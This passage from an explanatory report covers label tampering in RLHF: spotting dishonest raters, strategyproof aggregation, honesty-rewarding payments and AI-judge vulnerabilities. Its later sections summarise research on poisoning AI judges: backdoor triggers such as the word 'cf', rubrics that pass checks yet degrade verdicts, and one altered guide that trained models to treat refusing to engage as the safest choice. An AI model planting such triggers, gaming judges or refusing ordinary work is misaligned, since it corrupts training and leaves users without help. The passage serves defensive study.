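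They calculate how much such an effect would matter if it exists. If a fraction f of judgements come from raters under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing a certain kind of answer by δ, the overall preference for that kind of answer rises by f × δ. With f = 20% and δ = 15 percentage points, it rises by 3 points, enough to turn an even split into 53 to 47. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions would not remove this shift.

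Shared conditions would also make a large group less informative than it looks. Suppose 1,000 raters give one judgement each and work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between judgements in the same group. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that the 1,000 judgements carry only about as much information as 48 independent ones. They chose the 0.1 for illustration, since nobody has measured the correlation among raters.

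If 200 contractors at one firm started to favour comforting answers in the same month, the developer might suspect a campaign. Strain would be a more likely explanation if the change grew during long sessions or after a run of distressing prompts. Strain would be less likely if the change disappeared once the developer accounted for topic, model version and changes to the instructions. Comparing the contractors only with one another would reveal little, because they would all have changed together.

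### When the labels are identical

Suppose 12 raters always prefer the more enthusiastic of two answers about herbal medicine. They make the same choice when an item comes up again, pass gold questions on other subjects and work at normal speed. They may sincerely trust herbal medicine, or a supplement company may be paying them.

Bayes' rule describes how much the labels can reveal:

odds of a campaign after seeing the labels = odds before × (chance of these labels from a campaign / chance of these labels from sincere raters)

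If both groups would choose the enthusiastic answer every time, the fraction in brackets is 1. A developer that thought there was a 5% chance of a campaign should still think so after seeing the labels, even with a million more of the same kind. No statistical method can use these labels to tell the groups apart, because both groups produce the same data. The developer then has to find other evidence, act without knowing, or use an aggregation rule that doesn't depend on identifying tamperers.

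Labels are stronger evidence of tampering when no plausible opinion would explain them. Few people sincerely prefer wrong answers to arithmetic questions, or prefer harmful answers only when a meaningless phrase appears in the prompt. A hidden backdoor may be easier to recognise as deliberate than a campaign to skew labels on medicine or politics, if someone examines the right items. Tampering is hardest to tell from honest disagreement on contested questions, where excluding sincere raters also does the most harm.

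### Evidence beyond the labels

If a developer asks raters for written reasons, it can test them. Suppose a rater rejects sceptical answers about herbal medicine and says they are condescending. The developer can show that rater politely worded sceptical answers. If the rater keeps rejecting them, the stated reason is probably not the real one. This doesn't prove the rater lied, since Wu's participants sincerely defended choices they had not made. A tamperer can also write a convincing reason for a false choice.

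Interviews can uncover misunderstandings that repeated items miss. Two raters may each apply "helpful" consistently, even though one takes it to mean informative and the other takes it to mean emotionally supportive. For important datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they interpret the criteria and reach their judgements. If the 12 herbal medicine enthusiasts turned out to be following an ambiguous instruction, rewriting it would be better than dismissing them.

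Reassigning items at random can separate some of the other explanations. If a shift appears at only one firm, the developer can swap a random sample of that firm's items with items from another firm. If the second firm's raters make the same unusual choices on the items they receive, the cause is probably in the material. If the first firm's raters continue to make unusual choices on the other firm's items, the cause is more likely to be their views, working conditions or coordination. Giving a random half of those raters a break from distressing material would then test whether strain is responsible.

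An experiment could also test the motive directly. Tamperers falsify ratings to change a model, so they have less reason to falsify ratings that won't be used for training. A developer could tell raters, truthfully, that it will not train on certain randomly chosen batches, and compare their choices there with those on similar items in other batches. Raters who sincerely prefer enthusiastic answers should choose much the same way in both, judging by the small effects de Quidt and colleagues found when they told people what researchers expected. If the group's preference for such answers fell sharply in the unused batches, that would be evidence of tampering. If it didn't fall, the raters might be sincere, or might not have believed the promise. There appears to be no published trial of this test on raters.

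The most direct evidence may come from outside the rating system, such as a payment from the supplement company or messages in which raters agree on their answers. As with the juror in *Spruill*, such evidence removes the need to guess at a person's reasoning. A developer can drop a few ratings on weaker grounds, but it should have evidence of this kind before accusing a rater of sabotage.

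## Can better rules make tampering pointless?

A developer that can't tell tamperers from honest dissenters can still choose how to combine ratings and how to pay for them. Under some rules a rater gains nothing by giving a false rating, and under others a false rating does little harm. Economists call the study of such rules mechanism design.

### Means and medians

Suppose five raters each report how much they like humour in a chatbot's answers, and the developer needs one figure for the group. Four report 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7, and the fifth reports −10. The mean is −1.52, so one person has made a group that likes humour seem to hate it. The median, the middle figure when all five are in order, is 0.6 and would be 0.6 whatever the fifth rater reported.

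A subtler rater whose honest figure is 0.3 might want the group's figure to be 0.3 too. If the developer takes the mean and the rater can guess the other four figures, the rater can get exactly 0.3 by reporting −0.9. If the developer takes the median, the result is 0.6 whether the rater reports −0.9 or the honest 0.3. The honest figure is already below the median, so reporting a lower one changes nothing, and reporting one above the median could only raise the result.

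A rule is strategyproof if no participant can gain by misreporting a preference. The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that a median rule has this property when each person has one ideal result and likes other results less the further they are from it.

The median also limits saboteurs, who may have no particular figure in mind. Two saboteurs in a group of five can't push the median outside the range of the three honest figures, though three could set it anywhere.

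### Raters who want a different model

Training a chatbot is harder, because raters compare whole answers and each answer has many features. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study raters who want the finished model to suit them and who don't expect to earn more by lying. Each rater i gives every feature a weight θ, and values an answer at

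r = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + ...

where φ₁, φ₂ and so on are the amounts of each feature in the answer. Each rater judges n pairs that the developer has chosen in advance. Honest raters choose with the probabilities that the Bradley-Terry formula gives for their true weights, and dishonest raters choose as somebody with other weights would.

Write J for the average value of the finished model to one rater, measured with that rater's true weights. A training method is strategyproof if, for every rater and whatever the others report,

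J(after honest choices) ≥ J(after choices based on any false weights)

In one of the paper's examples, one rater cares only about one feature, say accuracy, and the other only about a second, say warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, and answer B scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on warmth. If the developer adds up the two raters' values, A wins by 1 to 0.75. The first rater can change this by pretending to dislike warmth as much as they like accuracy. A's reported total then falls to 0.5, B wins, and the first rater gets 0.75 instead of 0.5.

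A lie can do far more damage if it concerns a feature that nobody cares about. Here is a version of the paper's example with ten raters, in which weights can go up to 9:

| | Accuracy | Formality | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer B | 0 | 0.10 | 0.995 |

Nine raters care only about accuracy and give it a weight of 1. The tenth cares only about formality and also gives it a weight of 1. If everyone is honest, answer A is worth 9 × 0.99, or 8.91, to the group, and answer B is worth 0.10. But A is worth nothing to the tenth rater, who therefore claims to care only about emoji, with a weight of 9. This raises B's reported total to 8.96, so B wins. The group gets an answer worth 0.10 instead of 8.91, and Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the 0.10 can be made as small as one likes.

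Raters who only compare answers can't enter a weight of 9 directly, but they can get the same effect by choosing consistently. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a rater who always picks the answer with more emoji will appear to have a strong preference for emoji, because a weak preference would produce less consistent choices.

The example shows that raters can manipulate a published method that estimates each rater's weights separately and then maximises the group's total. The paper also shows that raters can manipulate MaxMin-RLHF, which is designed to do as well as possible for the least satisfied rater.

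### Why honesty can be expensive

When a group chooses between two answers by majority vote, nobody can gain by lying, because voting against the answer you prefer only makes it less likely to win. But the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem of the 1970s shows that with three or more answers, voters can manipulate broad classes of voting rules, except where a single voter, a "dictator", determines the outcome (*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, 2026).

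Kleine Buening and colleagues use the theorem to prove that, with k raters, any strategyproof training method can do k times worse than the best possible model. The proof turns a training method into a voting rule. There is one prompt with several possible answers, and each rater values their favourite at 1, their second choice at slightly less than 1, and the rest at almost nothing. The raters' comparisons are the votes, and the trained model's answer wins. If no rater can gain by lying to the training method, none can gain by lying under this voting rule. By the theorem, either one rater always decides, or the rule only ever chooses between the same two answers.

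Suppose the first of ten raters always decides. That rater's favourite answer is worthless to the other nine, who all favour the first rater's second choice. The model gives an answer worth about 1 to the group in total, when the second choice was worth almost 10. A rule that always chooses between the same two answers can do even worse, because every rater's first and second choices may be among the answers it never picks.

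Using chance doesn't avoid the problem. A developer could pick a rater at random and follow that person's choice, which gives nobody a reason to lie. But if all ten raters have different favourites and the same second choice, the result is again worth about 1 instead of almost 10. The theorem has been extended to rules that use chance, and the same limit holds for every strategyproof method.

This is a worst case, and most groups of raters don't disagree so neatly. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* points out that the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't show how hard manipulation is. The rater who lied about emoji had to know which answers were competing, how much the other nine raters valued accuracy and how the developer would combine the weights. A contractor who sees a few hundred pairs is unlikely to know all this, though a crude exaggeration might still help them.

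### The pessimistic median

To get closer to both aims, Kleine Buening and colleagues add assumptions and apply the median to raters' weights. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Estimate each rater's weights from that rater's own comparisons.
2. Work out a range of plausible weights around each estimate.
3. Find the medians, feature by feature, that are possible within those ranges.
4. Score each possible model by the least favourable of these medians, and choose the model with the highest score.

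The last step, the "pessimistic" part, stops the developer from relying on a badly measured weight. In the emoji example, the median weights are 1 for accuracy and 0 for both formality and emoji, so answer A wins despite the lie.

If the developer knew everyone's reported weights exactly, lying would never help. In practice it has to estimate them, and an error can turn a small positive median into a negative one, which may give somebody a reason to lie. The paper proves that, with probability 1 − δ, a rater's gain from lying is at most

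constant × κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

Here d is the number of features, k is the number of raters and n is the number of comparisons per rater. κ is larger when a rater's comparisons cover the range of possible models poorly. Quadrupling the comparisons per rater halves the limit. The paper doesn't give a value for the constant, so a developer can't use the formula to work out how tempting a lie would be in a particular project.

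The resulting model also approaches the best one as raters and comparisons increase, but it needs a lot of data. One part of the upper bound on its shortfall grows in proportion to k/√n, where k is the number of raters and n is the number of pairs each rater judges. If the developer doubles the number of raters, each must judge about four times as many pairs to keep that part from growing, or about eight times as many judgements in total.

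The assumptions are demanding. The developer must know the relevant features, and each rater's satisfaction must be a simple weighted sum of them. The developer must also be able to adjust every feature independently, but a chatbot can't be both as brief and as thorough as possible. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave more complicated reward functions to future work.

Using the median can also leave some honest raters with no influence on the result. In the example, it gives formality a weight of 0, although one rater sincerely wanted it. If four of the ten raters were blind and needed descriptions of images, and the other six didn't care, the median weight for descriptions would also be 0. And the median doesn't protect against tampering on questions where honest raters are closely divided, as in the herbal medicine example.

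### Voting on one comparison at a time

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more encouraging result for a different kind of decision. In its model, raters vote separately on each pair of answers, and each person cares about the average effect of all the choices the AI makes between such pairs. A false vote on one pair makes the AI more likely to choose the answer that is worse for the rater and changes nothing on other pairs, so raters always do best by voting honestly.

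Ordinary RLHF can come close to making tampering pointless. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that pooling everybody's comparisons has the same average effect as answering each question the way a randomly chosen rater would. If raters also choose without random error, the method is strategyproof, and each person's influence on a pair equals their share of the labels for it. The proof assumes that preferences are linear, as in Kleine Buening's model, and that the trained AI faces the same mix of pairs in use as in training.

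However, a chatbot normally has many possible answers, so the votes on different pairs affect one another. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes earlier work by Siththaranjan and colleagues, who found that standard training can act like a Borda count when the data leave out whatever explains the raters' disagreements. A Borda count gives each answer a point for every vote it wins against another answer, which can reward raters for lying about their preferences.

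Suppose three raters prefer X to Y and Y to Z, while two prefer Y to X and X to Z. If all five vote honestly on every pair, X gets 8 points, Y gets 7 and Z gets none. The two who favour Y can vote for Z over X, although they think Z is worse. X then drops to 6 points, Z gets 2, and Y wins with 7. If the finished model chose between X and Z as often as between X and Y, the lie would also harm these two raters, because the model would sometimes choose Z over X. If it only gives the highest-scoring answer, the lie does them no harm. The last step of RLHF pushes a model towards high-scoring answers, so real training probably lies somewhere between these two cases.

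### Paying raters to be honest

Contractors also care about money, so a developer can try to make honest answers pay better than dishonest ones. Peer prediction is a family of payment rules for questions that have no answer key. These rules base each person's pay on how their answer compares with other people's.

The simplest such rule would pay two raters for agreeing, but both could then always choose the left-hand answer. Gao, Mao and colleagues warn in *Trick or Treat* that participants who coordinate can satisfy the rules while providing no useful information. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) note in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* that under the original peer prediction method, coordinated false answers often pay more than honest ones. That method also requires the organiser to know in advance how likely different opinions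 are.

Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed a rule for comparisons that uses three raters. Dana compares answers A and B, Eli compares C and B, and Fay compares C and A. If Dana finds A better than B, this suggests that A is strong and B is weak. She should therefore expect Eli to choose C more often than Fay does. The rule scores her report by

score = (Dana × Eli) − (Dana × Fay)

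where each name stands for +1 if that person chose the answer listed first in their pair, and −1 otherwise. Suppose Dana thinks that A is better, and expects Eli to choose C with probability 60% and Fay to choose C with probability 40%. Treating their choices as independent, the scores are:

| Eli chooses | Fay chooses | Probability | Dana reports A | Dana reports B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | C | 24% | 0 | 0 |
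| C | A | 36% | +2 | −2 |
| B | C | 16% | −2 | +2 |
| B | A | 24% | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | | | **+0.4** | **−0.4** |

At ten cents a point on top of her normal fee, Dana gains an average of four cents by answering honestly and loses an average of four by lying. If all three always chose the answer listed first, the bonus and penalty would cancel, so they would gain nothing by coordinating this way. In tests on real data about sushi preferences and music listening, Chen and colleagues found that honesty had the stronger incentive, though the data didn't fit their assumptions perfectly.

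The rule can't detect lying if everybody lies in the same way. Reversing all three answers leaves every score unchanged, so a group that always reported the worse answer would earn as much as an honest one. A few tamperers among many honest raters couldn't exploit this, because the developer would usually match them with honest people.

A more serious problem is that the rule can penalize honesty when a rater knows she is in the minority. Suppose Dana sincerely prefers A but knows that most people prefer B. She might then expect Eli to choose C only 40% of the time and Fay 60%. Honesty now earns her −0.4 and lying earns +0.4. The guarantee assumes that all raters start with the same beliefs and treat their own opinion as a clue to everyone else's. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026), which uses peer prediction to train and evaluate language models, calls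 the assumption of shared beliefs unrealistic. It proves that honesty can be approximately the best policy without that assumption if the group is large and varied enough and people's beliefs don't differ too much.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec introduced in 2004, is kinder to unpopular views. It asks people for their own answer and for a guess at how many others will give each answer. One part of the score rewards accurate guesses, and the other rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people guessed:

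information score = log(actual share / average guess)

The "average" here is a geometric mean. If 30% of raters prefer an enthusiastic answer about herbal medicine but the average guess was 20%, each of them scores log(1.5), or 0.41. If the other 70% choose the sceptical answer but the average guess for it was 80%, each of them scores −0.13. The method relies on people thinking their own opinion is more common than others think it is, so they have reason to expect an honest answer to score well.

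Raters may not understand these methods. Lehmann (2024), in a review of truth serums and peer prediction, concludes that most are too complex to explain easily to research subjects, which makes them hard to test. A rater who can't follow the formula has to trust the developer's claim that honesty is rewarded.

### When the rater cares about more than pay

These payment rules assume that people want as much money as possible. According to *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014), earlier research on peer prediction assumed that people benefit only from the payment, not from how their answers are used. A tamperer, by definition, wants to change how the developer uses the answers.

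In Dana's case, a false report costs eight cents on average, so 200 of them would cost $16. This might discourage someone who tampers for fun, but not someone who thinks AI threatens humanity, and a supplement company could easily reimburse the rater. Paying a dollar a point would raise the cost to $160, but an honest rater's pay would swing by up to $2 in either direction on every comparison, largely by luck.

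In *Information Elicitation from Rowdy Crowds*, Schoenebeck, Yu and Zhang consider a crowd of self-interested participants, who respond to payment, and adversaries, who may work together to disrupt the system. They design payments that keep honesty approximately the most profitable choice for the self-interested participants despite the adversaries. The adversaries can still lie, so the developer also needs a way to limit the effect of their answers.

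Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payments take account of what people want from the result by charging each participant for the loss their report causes everyone else. Suppose three organisations share a chatbot. The first would pay $50 to have it answer bluntly, while the second would pay $30 and the third $10 to keep it cautious. The chatbot becomes blunt because $50 is more than the others' combined $40, and the first organisation pays $40 to cover their loss. If bluntness were worth only $35 to the first organisation, it could still win by claiming $50, but it would end up $5 worse off.

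Kleine Buening and colleagues cite several projects that adapt VCG payments to RLHF, including work by Sun and colleagues on fine-tuning, but consider the payments often impractical. They might suit companies that have money at stake in how a model behaves, but contractors expect to be paid for their opinions, not charged. The payments also wouldn't stop a wealthy saboteur. A rival that valued the damage to the model at more than everybody else's loss could report this truthfully, pay the charge and get a worse model.

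Influence can serve as a reward instead of money. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) considers people who give feedback over many rounds and want long-term influence or pay. In one example, a navigation company asks drivers whether a route is congested between 5:20 and 5:40 pm. Each driver reports a probability, and the company trains its model on a weighted average of these reports. When road sensor data arrive later, the company gives accurate drivers more weight in the next round and inaccurate ones less.

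Hao and Duan prove that these drivers do best by reporting honestly. They also prove that the system's total extra loss, compared with always following the most accurate driver, grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds. The guaranteed limit on the average extra loss per round is therefore a tenth as large over 10,000 rounds as over 100. Under a median, this average need not shrink, because the median never gives full weight to the most accurate driver.

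This method works only if the truth eventually becomes known. Road sensors can show whether a route was congested, but there is no similar way to establish which of two poems is better. The method also depends on people wanting influence for its own sake or for the money it brings. Someone who wants influence in order to misuse it could report honestly for 50 rounds, lie in the next about the subject they care about, and accept that their reports will count for less afterwards.

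### Planning for some false labels

Other methods assume nothing about what raters want and are designed to tolerate a certain share of false data. According to Kleine Buening and colleagues, a 2024 method by Mandal and colleagues is designed for an adversary who can change both the answers and the labels in a fixed fraction of the training examples. Work by Bukharin and colleagues from the same year considers an adversary who can only reverse preferences. Such methods can cover saboteurs, paid agents and honest people who make mistakes, because they don't depend on why a label is false.

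A vote count illustrates the approach. Suppose 62% of labels favour answer A over answer B, and up to 5% of all labels may be false. If all the false labels favoured A, then A's share of the honest labels is 57 out of 95, or 60%. If they all favoured B, it is 62 out of 95, or 65%. A has a majority of the honest labels in both cases. But if 52% of labels favour A, its share of the honest labels could be anywhere from 49.5% to 54.7%, so the developer can't be sure that a majority of them favour A.

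The developer has to choose the 5% figure because nobody knows how common tampering is. A limit on the whole dataset may also be a poor guide to one subject. In the herbal medicine example, 5% of the dataset is five times the number of labels on that subject. To protect narrow subjects, the developer needs a separate limit for each and should expect those limits to be higher.

A small amount of trusted checking can help when many raters are unreliable. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) studies a crowd in which an unknown share of workers rate items reliably and the rest may do anything. The manager also judges a few items personally, and the method uses those judgements to help find the best items. The number of items the manager must check doesn't grow with the size of the crowd, but it does grow with the precision required. Under the paper's formula,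 halving the tolerated share of bad items requires about four times as much checking.

The method suits questions on which reliable people broadly agree about quality. On a question of values, the manager would use their own opinions to judge who was reliable, so sincere people with other values could lose influence along with the saboteurs.

### Random assignment, more raters and limits on influence

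Simpler precautions don't require a theory of what raters want. A developer can assign comparisons at random instead of letting raters pick them. This mainly hinders people who want to influence the model on one subject, including paid agents, because they would otherwise take every item about it. It does little against a saboteur who will damage any answer. When the work needs expertise, the developer can still assign items at random among qualified raters, but if there are only a few, each will still get a large share of the items.

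Random assignment also limits how far whoever hands out the work can skew the results. Liu and colleagues studied how that person could steer a model through honest raters by choosing who rates what. Using ratings that 48 people had given to videos of road hazards, they trained some models on assignments chosen to raise the hazard scores and others on assignments chosen to lower them. With one type of network, the scores ended up 7.04 points apart on a 100-point scale. When a rule that ignored past judgements decided half of the assignments, the gap fell to 2.76 points, with no change in anyone's workload.

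Having several people judge each pair makes it harder for one tamperer to decide the result. The table gives the probability that a single tamperer's vote settles a majority decision when the other raters are honest and judge independently.

| Raters per pair | Each honest rater has a 90% chance of choosing A | Each honest rater has a 60% chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 18% | 48% |
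| 5 | 5% | 35% |

Having several raters judge each item works whatever the tamperer's motive, but much better on clear questions than on contested ones. It is also expensive: a budget that covers 9,000 pairs with one rater each covers only 3,000 with three. It gives little protection if somebody chooses all the raters with a result in mind. When Liu and colleagues doubled the number of raters per video from three to six, the gap between their models fell only from about 7.0 points to 6.3.

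Majority decisions can also erase minority views. If 5% of raters hold a view and the developer picks three raters at random, there is a less than 1% chance that at least two of them hold it. Training on the split of votes, instead of only the winning answer, preserves some of the minority's preference.

A developer can also cap each person's share of the data on a subject. With a cap of 1%, it would take 17 tamperers to supply a sixth of the labels. This works well against a lone saboteur or an aggrieved user with a lot of spare time, but less well against an organisation that can recruit more people. The cap may also harm small communities. If only 12 raters spoke a particular dialect, they could supply at most 12% of the labels on how a chatbot should speak it, and people who didn't speak it would supply the rest.

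Another kind of cap limits how strongly a person's preferences can count. In the emoji example, the developer could scale each person's weights so that their largest was 1. The lie would then add only about 1 to answer B's total, and A would win easily. But somebody with epilepsy who needs a chatbot to avoid flashing images would count no more than somebody who mildly enjoys them.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that following randomly chosen raters can lose almost all of the possible benefit when a few people care intensely about something and most others have a weak preference the other way. They found no pattern that extreme in four real datasets. But both this method and ordinary RLHF would have left some of the 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers worse off than a model that chose at random. Guaranteeing everyone a minimum level of benefit prevented this but lowered the average.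 If the guarantee depended on what people reported, it would probably give them a new reason to exaggerate how much an answer harmed them.

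## Would replacing raters with AI judges remove the problem?

A developer could try to avoid tampering by letting an AI system do the rating. People would still write that system's instructions, label the examples it learns from and check its ratings. This work would take far fewer people than rating does now, but each would influence much more of the training data.

### From written principles to ratings

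In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained a chatbot to avoid harmful answers without any human labels showing which answers were harmful. Instead, they used about ten written principles, which they called a constitution.

The training had two stages. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful answered requests that people had written to provoke harmful replies. The researchers had it criticise each answer according to a randomly chosen principle and rewrite the answer, several times. They trained a new model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the new model produced two answers to each request, and an AI judge chose the one that better fitted a principle. The researchers mixed these choices with human comparisons about helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture and continued as in ordinary RLHF. Human raters preferred the finished chatbot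 to chatbots trained on human labels about harm.

Bai and colleagues point out that nobody can feasibly read tens of thousands of human labels and summarise their combined effect, whereas anyone can read ten principles. But they chose the principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way and thought a larger group of stakeholders should rewrite them.

Anthropic's January 2026 announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, explains that the company now uses a much longer constitution at various stages of training. Claude uses it to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. Anthropic still uses human raters too.

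Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) call *Claude's Constitution* "the final authority on our vision for Claude". It names two lead authors and three other people, and credits several Claude models and "many other contributors". *Claude's Constitution* warns that training even a narrow behaviour can have broad effects. For example, training Claude to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations might make it more concerned with protecting itself than with helping the user. A sentence that somebody added to the document in bad faith could have similarly broad effects.

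### Tampering with the scoring guide

Developers often check a scoring guide by measuring how well an AI judge using it agrees with people on a set of test comparisons, then use the guide on other material. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) searched for guides that would pass such a check but produce bad verdicts elsewhere.

The researchers started with a guide written by people and had a language model rewrite it repeatedly to correct the judge's mistakes. Some of these were real mistakes from the test comparisons, and the others were correct verdicts on the target material that they had falsely marked as wrong. They kept only the rewrites that did at least as well as the original on held-out test comparisons, and from those chose the one that did worst on the target material. They never altered the judge or the answers it compared.

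The table shows the largest drops in agreement with human choices for each kind of task. A judge that picked at random would score about 50%.

| | Test comparisons | Target material |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, original guide | 72.8% | 61.9% |
| Helpfulness, altered guide | 73.2% | 52.4% |
| Harmlessness, original guide | 68.6% | 82.6% |
| Harmlessness, altered guide | 70.6% | 54.7% |

In two other pairings of test and target material, agreement on the target fell by 4.6 and 7.1 percentage points.

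Someone reading the altered guides might not have noticed the problem. In blind comparisons, both people and AI models tended to prefer the altered guides to the originals. One altered guide favoured short answers and another treated refusing to engage as the safest choice, and either could pass for a sensible policy. Models trained on verdicts produced with the altered guides learned these faults. On the target material, an independent AI judge preferred these models to ones trained with the original guide only about 40% of the time.

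The usual precautions helped unevenly. Requiring the guide to pass a second set of test comparisons cut the largest fall in helpfulness from 9.5 points to 4.3, but left the 27.9-point fall in harmlessness unchanged. A majority vote among three AI judges reduced the harmlessness fall only to 25.7 points, probably because all three followed the same guide.

A harmful guide, like a false label, doesn't prove tampering. When the researchers had a model rewrite the helpfulness guide without any information about results, agreement on the target material still fell from 61.9% to 57.2%, about half the drop caused by the deliberate search. To steer the search, an editor also needs examples from the target material, which an employee would get more easily than an outsider would.

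### Tampering with the judge's training

Some AI judges learn from human labels as well as from a guide. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained a small model on part of a human-labelled dataset, then had it label the rest for a larger model. Each new label counted according to the small model's confidence:

weight = 2 × (P − 0.5)

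Here P is the Bradley-Terry probability that the chosen answer is better. A label has no weight when P is 50% and a weight of 0.46 when P is 73%.

The larger model did about as well when trained with human labels on only 20% of the data as when trained with human labels on all of it. A separate reward model scored its answers above those of the untrained version 70.3% of the time with 20% human labels and 69.7% of the time with all human labels.

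A developer that saves money this way gives each remaining rater more influence. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 comparisons and one rater labels 1,000 of them. That rater supplies 1% of the human labels if people label the whole dataset, but 5% if they label only 20,000 comparisons. The AI judge then applies whatever it has learned from that rater to the other 80,000.

Afzali and colleagues tested whether false labels carry over in this way. They added comparisons to the small model's training data that marked a harmful answer as better. As the share of false labels rose from 5% to 20%, the larger model's score on safety prompts fell from 69.3% to 65.1%, although it had never trained on those labels. Without the confidence weighting, it fell from 70.1% to 62.2%. The weighting would probably help less against tamperers who all gave the same false verdict on one subject, because the judge could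 learn to be confident in that verdict.

*BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a malicious rater could plant a backdoor in an AI judge that scores answers from 1 to 5. The simulated rater could alter examples and their scores but not choose which examples the developer used. The researchers put a trigger in a random 10% of the training examples and gave them the top score. When the trigger was the meaningless word "cf", the average score of answers containing it rose from 1.35 to 2.96. When it was a particular writing style, the average rose from 2.38 to 4.62. But the judge's scores for ordinary answers then matched another AI model's much less often, which might have alerted a developer.

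The paper's main result is that corrupting 1% of the data can triple a score, but this assumes the attacker also chooses which examples to corrupt. The malicious rater failed against a judge that compares two answers, a task closer to most rating work. That judge picked the attacker's model 27.5% of the time before the attack and 25% after it.

Tong and colleagues also found a simple remedy, which was to average the parameters of two corrupted judges, one trained to score answers and the other to compare them. In the malicious-rater case, the combined judge no longer gave the top score to any answer containing "cf". But "cf" is a rare word, the most conspicuous kind of trigger they tried, so this result is weaker evidence that averaging works against subtler triggers.

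### When the model skews its own ratings

Ratings can push a model in a bad direction even if every judge is honest, because the model being trained usually writes the answers that the judges compare. If its better answers tend to share an unwanted feature, judges who choose them for their quality also reward that feature. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) named this problem in *Alignment Tampering*.

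Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to respond to requests containing "can you" with roughly equal chances of giving a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor answer that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the researchers paired the best with the worst. In 41% of the pairs, only the better answer mentioned AI, while in 0.1% only the worse one did. When people did the ranking, the figures were 36% and 1%. Training on GPT-4.1's choices raised the share of answers that mentioned AI from 19% to nearly 100%.

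When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time. When the researchers selected the best of up to 16 answers from models with other biases, a larger share promoted Coca-Cola or claimed that one sex was superior.

Despite its name, alignment tampering can happen even when every judge is honest and the model has no motive and doesn't know it is in training. Checking the judges' honesty would therefore not reveal it, so a developer would have to examine the answers instead. When Hahm and colleagues made the two kinds of answer equally good, the bias did not grow, but a developer can arrange such comparisons only for a feature it already suspects. Two specialised reward models slowed the bias's growth but also held back improvements in quality.

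The researchers created the link between quality and bias on purpose, and they say it is an open question whether ordinary training produces one. A person could also create such a link, for instance by writing the example answers that a model imitates before the rating begins. That would be sabotage, but the ratings that amplified the link could all be sincere.

### What users notice and AI judges miss

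Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, make a case for keeping people involved. They studied 1,000 examples from real conversations in which users had objected to a chatbot's answer in their own words. Two models each tried to improve the answer, once with the user's objection and once without it. The larger model fixed 70% of the problems without the objection and 89% with it, while the smaller model fixed 26% without it and 53% with it.

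The researchers then selected pairs in which only the version written with the user's feedback had fixed the problem. An AI judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, preferred that version in 34% of the larger model's pairs and 54% of the smaller model's. In the rest, it chose the other version or declared a tie.

These figures are uncertain because an AI model also labeled which problems were fixed, and on real conversations its labels agreed only weakly with those of human annotators (a kappa of 0.24). The evidence is better for answers with an error the researchers had inserted, such as reversing cause and effect, because agreement there was much higher (a kappa of 0.81). For these answers, the judge preferred the corrected version in 55% of the larger model's pairs and 81% of the smaller model's.

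AI judges seem to have most trouble with errors they could not fix on their own. As the judge, the larger model was right 88% of the time on errors it could fix unaided and 72% of the time on errors it could fix only with feedback. A more capable judge would presumably miss fewer errors, but users would still help catch the ones it missed.

User feedback is hard to protect because it is most valuable where an AI judge can't confirm it, which is also where a false correction would be hardest to catch. A developer that ignored every correction its AI judge rejected would stop some tampering but lose much of what users can teach the model.

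### How closely can a developer check a small group?

People still need to decide what the guide should reward, report errors that the judge misses, supply labels for testing it and keep those labels up to date. When Afzali's team used their small judge to rate new answers while the larger model was learning, the larger model scored only 55%, compared with 85% when an existing reward model rated them. They attribute the lower score to the new answers being unlike those the judge had learned from.

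A developer can afford to check these people's work much more thoroughly than that of thousands of raters. If it used to pay one rater to judge each of 100,000 comparisons and now needs human labels on only 5,000, it can have five people judge each one and still pay for only a quarter as many judgements. It could spend some of the savings on interviews and on investigating conflicts of interest, which would be too expensive for a large workforce.

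To protect the guide, a developer can record who proposed each change and require a second person to approve it. Reviewers liked Ding's altered guides, so the developer should also test what each change does. Without needing known answers, it can run the old and new guides on the same comparisons and have people read a sample of the verdicts that differ. Every comparison has two possible verdicts, so a fall of 27.9 percentage points in agreement with people means that at least 27.9% of the verdicts have changed. On 1,000 comparisons from the harmlessness target material, the developer would expect about 279 or more different verdicts. Honest improvements change verdicts too, and the test works only on subjects that the developer thinks to include.

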